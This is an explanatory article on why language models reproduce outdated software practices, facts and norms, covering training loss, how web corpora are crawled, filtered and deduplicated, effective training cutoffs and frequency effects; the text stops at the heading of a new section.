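# How Language Models Come to Prefer Outdated Practices, Facts and Norms

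## What the problem is and how language models learn from text

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting text, which it learns to do from an enormous collection of things people have written. The collection spans decades in which software tools, medical advice, laws and social attitudes changed, so it contains old versions of these alongside newer ones. Models quite often reproduce an old version, sometimes even when the collection also included the current one.

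Software developers run into this problem when they give routine work to a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes an agent that had to set up a new project for SharePoint, the company's platform for internal websites. Microsoft is replacing the tool that generates these projects, but the agent ran the old one even after testers told it to use the new one. According to Microsoft, tutorials, forum answers and public code for the old tool had accumulated for ten years, compared with six months for the new one.

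This kind of outdated answer is easy to miss because it usually still works. In *Behind SPFx Dev Skills*, Mastykarz (2026) had an agent upgrade a SharePoint project five times. All five upgraded projects built and ran, but the agent passed only 34 of 50 checks on whether the project's external packages were up to date.

### How training works

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) notes that OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, splits the year 2002 into "200" and "2". Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training checks those probabilities against real text. If the text runs "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris", an algorithm slightly adjusts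 the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that "Paris" becomes a little more probable after those words. The algorithm repeats this for each token in the training text.

The quantity that this procedure pushes down is the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for the token at position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ for everything before it. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true or when it was written. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) points out that next-token prediction treats all training text equally, so a tutorial from 2012 counts as much as one from last year. The paper adds that when the text contains several versions of a fact without clear dates, a model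 may blend them.

Developers train a language model on a body of text called a corpus. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, which can itself have parts. OLMo 2's developers trained it first on a large general web corpus and then on a smaller mix they had selected for quality. In post-training, which follows, developers train the model further using example answers, feedback from people or other AI systems, and tasks to complete. This stage shapes how the model responds, for instance whether it answers a question or continues the text with more questions. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, so most of what a model can recall about the world comes from the pretraining corpus.

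A model's training cutoff is the date its developer reports for the latest text in its training data. Meta reports September 2022 for Llama 2, and Google reports June 2024 for Gemma 2. Two models with the same cutoff could still have very different amounts of text from the year before it.

### Three ways to get the date wrong

The simplest failure is post-cutoff staleness, in which the model gives an outdated answer because the change came after its training cutoff. Keir Starmer became British prime minister in July 2024. Llama 2's corpus ends almost two years earlier, so without a search tool the model can at best name one of his predecessors. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares six models on 3,511 samples each. Llama 2, which has the earliest cutoff, produced more stale answers than any other model, partly because an earlier cutoff leaves more later years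 to ask about.

A model shows outdated preference when it gives the old answer although its training data also contained the current one. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this most clearly in *Set the Clock*. They drew 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, and compared models' replies with the correct answer for each year. Llama 2's replies best matched the answers for 2019, even though its training data ran to September 2022.

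Llama 2 might never have learned the later answers, which would also explain that result. To check, Zhao and colleagues trained it a little further to give answers from a target year, using 5,000 questions for which it could already produce that year's answer, or something close to it, within ten attempts. They then tested it on questions from other Wikipedia pages, with no date in the prompt. With 2022 as the target, its score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62%. The extra training had not supplied those answers, so the model must already have learned many of them but given other answers instead. Some of the gain could have come from practice with the style of the questions. But when the researchers trained the model towards 2010 instead, its score against the 2010 answers rose to as much as 2.8 times what it had been, which is hard to explain by such practice alone.

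Recency bias is the opposite, a preference for newer information even where an older version is the right one. Suppose a developer maintains a program that has to run on version 1 of a library and asks for a fix. A model with recency bias writes the fix for version 2, and the program breaks. This is an anachronistic error, an answer that is right for a different date or version than the one in the question.

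In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call over-reliance on historical data "nostalgia bias" and too much emphasis on novelty "neophilia bias." They gave models forecasting questions and compared accuracy on those that had closed shortly before a model's release with accuracy on older ones. Models most often did better on the older questions and least often did better on the newer ones. This is weaker evidence of a preference for outdated information than it looks, because the two sets contain different questions and the older ones may be easier. Zhu and colleagues also divided the questions by release date, which generally falls some months after the training cutoff, so part of the drop on recent questions could be due to the models lacking recent information.

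Of the three failures, outdated preference most needs explaining, because the model gives the old answer even though it could have learned the current one from its training text. Staleness has an obvious cause, and newer text is the obvious remedy. Recency bias appears to be less common, at least in the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, though a clumsy fix for outdated preference could easily produce more of it.

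A later cutoff does not by itself fix this. If a practice changed in 2023, a model with a 2022 cutoff can't have learned the new version. Its successor, with a 2024 cutoff, has some text about the new version but also every older page about the previous one, because adding newer text to a corpus doesn't remove the older text. The successor may therefore still favour the old version, which is outdated preference rather than staleness. Microsoft doesn't name the SharePoint agent's model or its cutoff, so the agent may have shown either failure or a mixture.

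### What "correct now" means

An answer can be called outdated only if someone can establish what the current answer is. In software, the maintainer usually does this by publishing a deprecation notice, which states that a function or tool is being phased out and ideally names its replacement. Even after a notice, both versions can be legitimate for a time. Microsoft's *SharePoint Framework CLI*, the documentation for the new SharePoint tool, announces that the new tool replaces the old generator but also labels it a pre-release version. The roadmap that Microsoft (2026) published in April scheduled the old generator's last version and the new tool's general availability for the same release, then due in September. The old generator was therefore still a defensible default in June, but the agent was clearly wrong to override an explicit instruction.

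In medicine, guidelines and verdicts on the evidence for a treatment change over time. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tests models on 512 questions for which the medical verdict has changed. It scores each model twice, first counting the outdated verdict as correct and then the latest one. The difference between the two scores indicates which verdict the model tends to favor.

Law has an authority to consult, the statute in force, but values have none. Even in law the newest version is not always the right one, because a court that hears a dispute over a contract from 2015 may have to apply the statute as it stood in 2015.

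### Early research: testing models on later text

Researchers measured staleness well before they studied preference. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues criticized the usual way of testing language models, which was to split a corpus at random into training and test sets, so that both came from the same years. People use a model on text written after its training, and a random split hides any difficulty this causes.

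So the DeepMind researchers trained pairs of models. In each pair, one model, which they called time-stratified, was trained only on text up to September 2017, while the control model's training data extended into 2018 and 2019. The two training sets were the same size, and the researchers tested both models on the same 24,000 documents, a thousand from each month of 2018 and 2019, that neither model had seen. Any difference in the results therefore came from the dates of the training text.

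Their measure was perplexity, which is the loss from the formula above, averaged over the $N$ words of the test text and turned back into a number of choices:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 21 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 21 equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better.

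| Corpus | Years covered | Control | Time-stratified | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT News Crawl) | 2007–2019 | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News (CustomNews) | 1969–2019 | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 1986–2019 | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The size of the increase depends partly on how much recent text the control model was trained on. On CustomNews, where the increase was largest, 35% of the control model's training data came from the test years, compared with about 6% on WMT.

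Lazaridou and colleagues also found that the time-stratified model fell further behind the other model as the test documents got further from September 2017. Raw perplexity can't show this reliably, because some months have longer documents, which raises perplexity, so they compared the two models month by month. In a further experiment, they kept the test set fixed and moved the training period back in six-month steps, as far as September 2012, using eleven training sets of equal size. Perplexity kept rising as the gap between the training period and the test set widened. The pattern also held for earlier test years and for German news.

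The time-stratified model's predictions worsened most for names and numbers. It did badly on political figures whose position had changed, such as Bolsonaro and Pompeo, and on terms tied to changing public attitudes, such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter". On WMT, its perplexity was about 110 for 287 words that were new or had suddenly become common in the test years, against 22 for all words. A model with 60% more weights predicted better overall, but its predictions worsened at the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller model with recent data was outperforming it.

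Continuing to train the model as new articles came in lowered its perplexity on new words from about 110 to 66 and slowed the decline in its performance, but made it worse at predicting older text.

Perplexity doesn't directly measure anything a user would notice, so Lazaridou and colleagues also tested models on 438 questions they wrote about who held which government office in 2019, such as who was prime minister of Canada on 8 June. The models' training data ended in different years from 2012 onwards, and those with older cutoffs were substantially less accurate. These questions test parametric knowledge, which is what a model can recall from its weights without documents or search. When the researchers supplied a news article with each question, a model with data to the end of 2008 did exactly as well on questions from 2009 as one with data to the end of 2009.

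These results all concern staleness. The time-stratified model had no text from 2018 or 2019, so it could not have chosen an outdated answer over a current one. The control model was trained on both old and new text, but the researchers measured how well it predicted articles, which doesn't show which of two competing answers it would give. Their questions about officials also included a date, so the models never had to infer which year was meant. A test for outdated preference needs a model trained on both the old and current answers, and a question that, like most questions from real users, doesn't specify a date.

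## How training text is spread over time

Most of a pretraining corpus usually comes from the web, and most open corpora take their web pages from Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes a new snapshot of the web roughly every month. According to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), the foundation has published more than 90 snapshots since 2013, each covering two to three billion addresses.

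The download date of a page in a snapshot is easy to mistake for the date of its text, which can be much older. *DHPLT* (2026), which sorts a large multilingual web collection by crawl year, points out that a crawler can download a page created in 2001. Few documents in that collection come from crawls before 2017, and the numbers peak in 2020 and 2024, so download dates can make the collection look newer than its text is.

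Crawlers also return to the same places. Paris and colleagues model the share of one crawl that reappears in another crawl $\Delta t$ rounds later as

$$g(\Delta t) = \kappa + (1-\kappa)\,c\,\alpha^{\Delta t}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a persistent core that every crawl fetches. Of everything outside the core, a crawl reaches a share $c$, and a share $\alpha$ survives from one round to the next. As the gap between two crawls grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the overlap levels off at $\kappa$. A simpler model without a core did not fit Common Crawl's records for 2020–2025. The fit uses whole domains, so it shows that the same sites keep coming back, but not how many of their pages stay unchanged.

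Repeated crawling gives an old page more chances to enter a corpus than a new one. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes RedPajama-V1, a corpus built to imitate the training data of Meta's first Llama model. It includes five crawl snapshots, one for each year from 2019 to 2023, and its developers removed duplicates only within each snapshot. A tutorial from 2015 that stayed online throughout could therefore enter the corpus five times, while one published in mid-2022 could enter only once, through the 2023 snapshot.

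### Extracting and filtering the text

To build the FineWeb corpus from 96 snapshots, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*) first extracted each page's main text from its HTML, leaving out menus and other boilerplate. This step can also remove the publication date, which some pages give only in a header or in structured data that readers never see. RedPajama-V2, a larger, web-only successor to RedPajama-V1, has a field for each page's download date but none for its publication date.

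The FineWeb team then blocked adult sites, kept pages that a classifier recognized as English, and discarded repetitive or low-quality text. About 36 trillion tokens remained. None of these rules uses dates, but a quality filter could still remove more text from some years than from others. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of C4, another Common Crawl corpus, from different years and found that measured quality was lower in the more recent ones. A filter with one threshold for all years would then remove more of the newer text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) found that average quality scores in two filtered corpora barely changed from year to year, but those averages cover only the pages that passed the filter, so we can't infer from them how many pages from each year failed.

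Filters also treat specialist text unevenly. Longpre and colleagues found that code, academic papers and text from PubMed, a biomedical research database, scored low on predicted quality. The original C4 rules discard any page containing a curly bracket, which removes a lot of code. Developers therefore often add specialist sources separately. Of the roughly 1.2 trillion tokens in RedPajama-V1, 59 billion come from the code-hosting site GitHub and 20 billion from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In the Pile, an older mixed corpus, about 15% of the text comes from PubMed, 9% is legal and 19% is code and mathematics.

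These are shares by source, not by age. The GitHub and Stack Exchange records in RedPajama-V1 have timestamps, so someone could count them by year, but Weber and colleagues give only a total for each source. The case that old text outweighs new in code, medicine and law therefore depends more on how developers assemble corpora than on a direct count.

### Removing duplicates

Comparing billions of pages word by word would take too long, so developers use shortcuts. FineWeb uses MinHash, which reduces each page to a short set of numbers calculated from its five-word sequences. The FineWeb team computed 112 such numbers per page, divided them into 14 groups of eight, and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers in any group matched. If $s$ is the share of five-word sequences that two pages have in common, the chance of a match is

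$$P(s) = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

With FineWeb's settings, MinHash has about a 77% chance of detecting two pages as duplicates if they share 75% of their word sequences, but only about a 5% chance if they share half. An extensively revised page and its old version can therefore both remain in the dataset. When MinHash finds a group of duplicates, FineWeb keeps one at random, regardless of date.

Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest. This deleted as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on the result did little better than models trained with the duplicates left in. To find out why, they trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that survived from a 2013 snapshot and another on text deleted from it. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The surviving text had more advertisements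 and incoherent lists of keywords, presumably because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls.

The team then removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. This also kept copies of the same page from different crawls. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) followed FineWeb in removing duplicates one snapshot at a time, for 101 snapshots from 2013 to 2024. *CCNet* (2019), the older pipeline behind RedPajama, also processes each snapshot independently.

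Some developers take dates into account. *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024), a corpus of mathematical web pages, looked for repeated addresses among snapshots from the same year and kept the more recent copy, which cut the collection from 5.4 to 3.9 billion samples. This replaces an old version of a page with its update, but only within a year. It also doesn't help when the old and new advice are on different pages, which is more common.

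Removing duplicates across snapshots changed the apparent dates of the text in RedPajama-V2. Weber and colleagues went through 84 snapshots, from April 2023 back to 2014, and flagged every exact duplicate of a page they had already seen. In the better-quality part of the corpus, this reduced 32.8 billion documents to 20.8 billion. Older snapshots had fewer unique documents, as expected when each is compared with everything newer, but the number dropped suddenly for crawls between 2014 and 2017. Weber and colleagues think Common Crawl started from a different list of addresses in those years. Thomas and colleagues found a matching jump in 2017, when the number of distinct sites doubled in one corpus and tripled in two others as Common Crawl expanded its coverage.

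If a page from 2015 was still online and unchanged in 2023, this procedure counts it once, under 2023. The drop therefore doesn't mean that little text from 2015 survives.

### Finding the effective cutoff

Because download dates are unreliable, a model's training cutoff may be a poor guide to what it has learned. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the effective cutoff to measure the difference. For a given source, such as Wikipedia, the effective cutoff is the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge.

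They collected 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages and saved a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. A model that has read the 2019 version of a page many times should find its wording easier to predict than that of the 2022 version. For each month, the researchers discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of results and averaged the rest to get $\bar{P}(m)$. They put these averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

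$$R(m) = \frac{\bar{P}(m) - \min \bar{P}}{\max \bar{P} - \min \bar{P}}$$

The effective cutoff is the month $m$ in which $R$ reaches zero.

| Model | Latest Common Crawl text | Wikipedia copy added | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | 2020 | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | February 2023 | None | About January 2020 |
| RedPajama | January 2023 | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |

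Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo all learned from the Pile, which contains the same copy of Wikipedia three times. RedPajama's developers included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model matched versions of the pages almost four years older. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, so the model must have learned the pages from copies on other sites.

To check that the training data explained these results, Cheng and colleagues searched almost 4 trillion tokens of it for copies of the same pages. They counted a document as a copy if at most about 20% of its characters differed from some version of the page, and assigned it to the month of the closest version. Months with many copies tended to have low perplexity.

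The researchers give two causes for the lag. First, deduplication misses some near-identical documents. In C4 they found two documents that differed only in their spacing, and other pairs differed only in their citation numbers. Second, new crawls contain old text. They report that a Common Crawl snapshot from 2023 includes Wikipedia versions going back to 2016. In RedPajama's training data, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, but that could also be because four of RedPajama's five snapshots were themselves from before 2023.

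Comparing two versions of Pythia gives stronger evidence that the number of copies matters. One was trained on the Pile as published, and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed, including the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. The second model had a less distinct minimum. Its effective cutoff was also earlier, because the removed copies happened to be of the newest text.

The perplexity minimum barely moved with model size, from 460 million to 12 billion weights in Pythia and from 7 to 65 billion in LLaMA. But a model that matches the wording of an old page won't necessarily give an old answer, because most of an article stays the same when one fact in it changes. Perplexity over 512 tokens therefore reflects much more than the fact a user might ask about.

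### Testing recall of recent events

Cheng's method needs the probability a model assigns to each token, which companies often don't provide for their commercial models. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead tests models with 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025, about seven for each week. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer. An algorithm then searches for dates when the average score changes abruptly.

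| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Dates of measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

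Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may correspond to different stages of training. However, twelve of the models they tested, from nine companies, had their first drop in February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have finished a stage of training in the same month. The questions may get harder then, or the web data these companies share may become sparser.

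Refusals also complicate the results, because a model that learned in post-training to decline questions about recent events scores zero on them even if it could have answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after its last drop. Stated cutoffs can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past them.

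LLMLagBench and *Dated Data* measure different things. A question about who won a match in 2024 has no earlier answer to compete with the right one, so LLMLagBench finds roughly where a model's knowledge runs out. The Wikipedia method finds which of several competing versions the model knows best. A model could do well on news from 2024 and still match the 2019 version of a page, and for outdated preference the Wikipedia result is the more relevant of the two. (A third approach, which the section on what date a model takes the present to be describes, estimates a cutoff from verb tenses.)

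### What a gap in years costs

Longpre and colleagues tested whether the age of a corpus affects performance on practical tasks. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each. Four of these differed only in the age of their data, which came from versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. The researchers then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further on example answers, for five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers. The examples and tests were sorted by year, so the researchers could fine-tune a model on examples from the same year as the test and see whether the age of its pretraining data still mattered.

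Each year between the pretraining data and the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even after fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test. A one-year gap between the fine-tuning examples and the test lowered scores more, by about 2.8 points. In a much smaller model with 20 million weights, the pretraining gap had almost no effect.

This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' success in moving Llama 2 towards the answers of a chosen year, because they mostly used fine-tuning to bring out answers the model had already learned. Fine-tuning can do much less for a model whose pretraining text ended before the relevant events.

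The penalty was steeper for tests newer than the pretraining data than for older ones. Thomas and colleagues found the same asymmetry in three newer corpora: FineWeb-Edu (a selection of educational pages from FineWeb), DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. In these corpora, pages from later crawls were longer, and the mix of subjects moved steadily away from that of 2013. One comparison represented the meaning of each document as a list of numbers. By that measure, the text within a single corpus shifted over the years about as much as DCLM and Nemotron-CC differed in 2013. Some of this reflects changes in what Common Crawl collects, such as the expansion in 2017. Scores from a detector of AI-written text also rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but most of the other trends began years earlier.

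The researchers then trained a separate model, with 411 million weights, on each year of each corpus and tested it on every other year. Some years are harder to predict than others, so they measured the excess loss:

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

On text from year $t$, a model trained on year $s$ had a higher loss than a model trained on year $t$. The difference grew steadily with the distance between the two years, and it was larger when $s$ was the earlier year.

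The asymmetry probably arises in part because crawls accumulate old pages. The 2022 crawl includes many pages written before 2014, whereas the 2014 crawl can't include anything written later. These older pages help the later model do better in this comparison, but they also make it possible for a model to prefer outdated information.

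## Why the more frequent answer wins

If a corpus contains both an old answer and its replacement, pretraining pushes a model to give each one a probability proportional to how often it appears. When the old answer appears more often, the model usually gives the old answer, even if it has also learned the new one.

### What minimizes the loss

Take a context $x$ that appears on many pages, such as "To create a new project, run", with different commands after it. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of those pages on which $y$ comes next, and $q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to $y$. The average loss on this context, also known as the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

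$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x) + \sum_y p(y \mid x)\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The first part on the right is the entropy of the answers. It depends only on the corpus, so training can't reduce it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the shares in the text. Because $\log z \le z - 1$ for any positive $z$,

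$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} \le \sum_y p(y \mid x)\left(\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right) \le 0$$

The left side is the divergence with its sign reversed, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero only when $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$ for every answer, and that is where the loss is lowest.

These shares combine all the years in the corpus. If $d$ is the date of a page,

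$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_d p(d \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, d)$$

The weight $p(d \mid x)$ is the proportion of the text about $x$ that dates from year $d$. A year therefore counts for more when people wrote more about the subject that year, whether or not their advice still holds. An undated question gets a mix of the answers from every year, which *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) calls averaging.

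When the context includes a date $d$, the loss is lowest when $q(y \mid x, d) = p(y \mid x, d)$, the distribution of answers on pages from that date alone. But a model can learn this distribution only from pages that show when they were written, and text extraction often removes the date. If few pages about a command show a date, the model has little evidence that the answer depends on the year, and adding a year to the question may not change the answer much. Other clues, such as a version number earlier in the same file, can sometimes substitute for a date.

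### A worked example

Suppose an old command appeared on 1,000 new pages a year for ten years, and its replacement has appeared on 3,000 new pages a year for six months. The corpus has 10,000 pages with the old command and 1,500 with the new one. The loss is lowest when the model gives the old command a probability of about 87% and the new one about 13%.

At those probabilities, the average loss on the command is 0.39, using natural logarithms. A model that gave the new command a 99% probability would have an average loss of about 4.0, so more training on this corpus would move it back towards the old command.

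If the model picks at random according to its probabilities, about one answer in eight uses the new command. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, every answer uses the old command, even though its share of the text is only 87%.

If nobody writes another page about the old command, the new one catches up three years and four months after its release, when each has 10,000 pages. If people keep writing 1,000 pages a year about the old command, catching up takes five years. A date could help much sooner, because even at that rate, 75% of the pages written in the first six months after the release would be about the new command.

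The old command also wins only if enough of the old pages give the same one. If they were split equally among eight commands, each would have 1,250 pages and the new command would be the most common, with 1,500. Greedy decoding would then choose the new command, unless the old commands began with the same token.

### When documents conflict

The derivation describes a model that has reached the lowest possible loss, which real models only approximate. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested how closely small models follow frequencies when their training data contains contradictions. The corpus had 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct solution and one wrong one. Krestnikov measured the probability a model assigned to the correct solution as a share of the total it assigned to that solution and every wrong one the error generator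 could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would assign the correct solution a 50% share.

When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent rule, the correct ones scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. In a similar experiment with models of up to 3 billion weights, the scores were between 49% and 51%. When the errors were random, the correct solutions scored 59% in a model with 86 million weights but had no such advantage in smaller models.

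The model's preference shifted when one rule had more training text than the other. When the false rule appeared in 60% of the training data, the model ranked the wrong solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs. This rose to 90% of pairs when the false rule appeared in 80% of the data.

An outdated practice resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors, because ten years of tutorials give the same command. These results suggest that training won't filter it out just because it is now wrong. They don't extend to every consistent error, though. A different false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each solution, left the correct answer with 55.6% in the largest model tested, and Krestnikov has no confirmed explanation.

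Pages also differ in how much they influence a model. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people. Each person had five biographies in one style and five in another, with conflicting facts. The model gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style one in 64% of tests, and the correctly spelled version a higher probability than the badly spelled one in 60%. Better writing on the newer pages could therefore cancel a moderate lead in page count for the older ones, but these effects look too small to overcome odds of 87 to 13.

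Li and colleagues think such preferences arise because some kinds of text agree more often with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they used pairs of conflicting biographies, attributing one in each pair to an issue of an invented newspaper numbered below 1,000 and the other to an issue numbered above 1,000. For some of the people, they added unlabeled biographies that mostly supported one side. When the added biographies supported the lower-numbered issues, the model came to prefer those issues for the other people too. If pretraining works the same way, a later date won't necessarily make a model favor a source, and could even make the model favor it less when most of the corpus agrees with older sources.

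### How often a fact has to appear

Page counts can also overstate a new answer's chances, because a model may not learn a rare fact at all. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies and found three phases. A model first learned which values were common overall, such as which universities appeared most often. Its loss then stayed for a while at the entropy of those values, the lowest loss possible for a model that knows nothing about individuals. It learned facts about particular people only after this plateau.

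The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. It was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, but the model then learned about the rarer people more slowly. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a similar pattern in real data, where facts mentioned more often in the corpus were more likely to be recalled correctly from early in training onwards.

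Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a sharper limit when they mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million weights learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% or less of the training text. Above 30%, its accuracy began to climb. At 20%, the model recalled almost nothing even after training long enough to see each biography about 3,000 times.

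Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and it lowers its total loss most by using that capacity for patterns that come up often. A fact is worth storing only if its share of the training text exceeds a threshold:

$$f_{\text{thres}} \sim \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Here $M$ is the model's capacity, which grows with its number of weights, and $\alpha$ describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. The theory predicted an exponent of about 1.28, and the experiments gave 1.15. At the measured value, doubling a model's size lets it learn facts that are about 2.2 times rarer.

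If the threshold in the worked example fell between 1,500 and 10,000 pages, the model would learn the old command and give the new one almost no probability, instead of 13%. A larger model could learn both, but its probabilities would then approach 87% and 13%, so the old command would still be more likely. The real threshold for a command is unknown. Gu and colleagues' biographies consist of arbitrary facts with no competing versions, and a new command may be easier to learn if it resembles others.

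If a tool has ten times as many users, it may have ten times as many pages about both the old and the new command. The ratio stays the same, but both commands are more likely to pass the threshold. A subject's popularity can also make an old answer harder to override. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which prompts contradicted facts that models had memorized. The more frequent the subject of the fact, the more likely the models were to give the memorized answer anyway.

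### Copies and deprecation notices

A model probably learns less from a thousand copies of one tutorial than from a thousand different tutorials. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on twenty invented facts, one after another. After the last one, it correctly answered 36.8% of questions about the earlier facts when trained on varied examples, but only 2.9% when trained on the same statements repeated. A practice that was standard for ten years has an advantage because many people have explained it in their own words.

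A deprecation notice has to name the old command, so in a simple count of mentions it adds to the old command's total, even though it is meant to promote the new one. How a model learns from the notice may depend on its wording. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents about invented events, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning an Olympic sprint, with warnings before and after the text that the story was false. One large model still answered as if the claims were true 88.6% of the time, up from 2.5% before the training and close to the 92.4% it reached without the warnings.

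Adding the true version of events reduced the rate to 39.9%. Putting the denial in the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", reduced it to 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other. By analogy, a banner saying "this page is out of date" above an old tutorial may have little effect, and writing "don't use the old command" in the tutorial itself may work better. The analogy is imperfect because an outdated instruction was once correct, and because a model in pretraining also sees other pages on the subject, unlike one fine-tuned on a single claim.

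One of the researchers also described rough early tests with retracted scientific papers. Some models gave a paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. This could have the same cause, but the models may also have been trained on copies of the paper from before its retraction.

### What post-training changes

The derivation applies to pretraining. In post-training, the target no longer has to match how often each answer appears in the corpus, so Zhao and colleagues could get Llama 2 to give newer answers it had already learned.

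Adding facts that the model doesn't know is harder. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new people, its recall of the people from pretraining collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the earlier biographies only partly helped. Fine-tuning on people the model already knew didn't cause this damage. Post-training is therefore better suited to correcting an outdated preference than to supplying a current answer that fell below the threshold in pretraining.

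### Frequency against recency

The experiments above vary how often a fact appears, but not when its sources were written. A direct test would train models on old and new answers with known dates, varying the number of pages for each answer independently of its age. No published study seems to have done this yet.

The order of training could matter as well. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a model on six sets of facts in sequence. They could then use its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to tell with about 90% accuracy whether it had learned about something early or late. A model can therefore retain some information about when it learned a fact, but in shuffled pretraining the order of learning is unrelated to when the text was written.

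The closest evidence on real facts comes from Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, including heads of government, chief executives and sports coaches, and tested four models that had only been pretrained. When the question gave no date, each model gave the earlier holder a higher probability than the later one in 53–54% of cases. Some of these errors could have occurred because the model hadn't learned the later name.

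The researchers therefore looked at cases in which a model gave the later name a reasonably high probability when the question included a date. In 4–10% of these, depending on the model, it preferred the later name with the date but the earlier name without it. They suggest that models may prefer the earlier names because those appeared more often in the training data, but they didn't count the mentions. The pattern was most common for heads of state, which would make sense if it occurs only when both names are well known.

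They then tried two other prompts on the cases where the date had made a difference. Putting a short date before the question made the models prefer the later name 61–81% of the time. Selection partly explains that figure, since a dated question had already worked in all of these cases. An instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact worked only 15–42% of the time. Unlike a date, it leaves the model to work out which year is current.

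## What date a model takes the present to be

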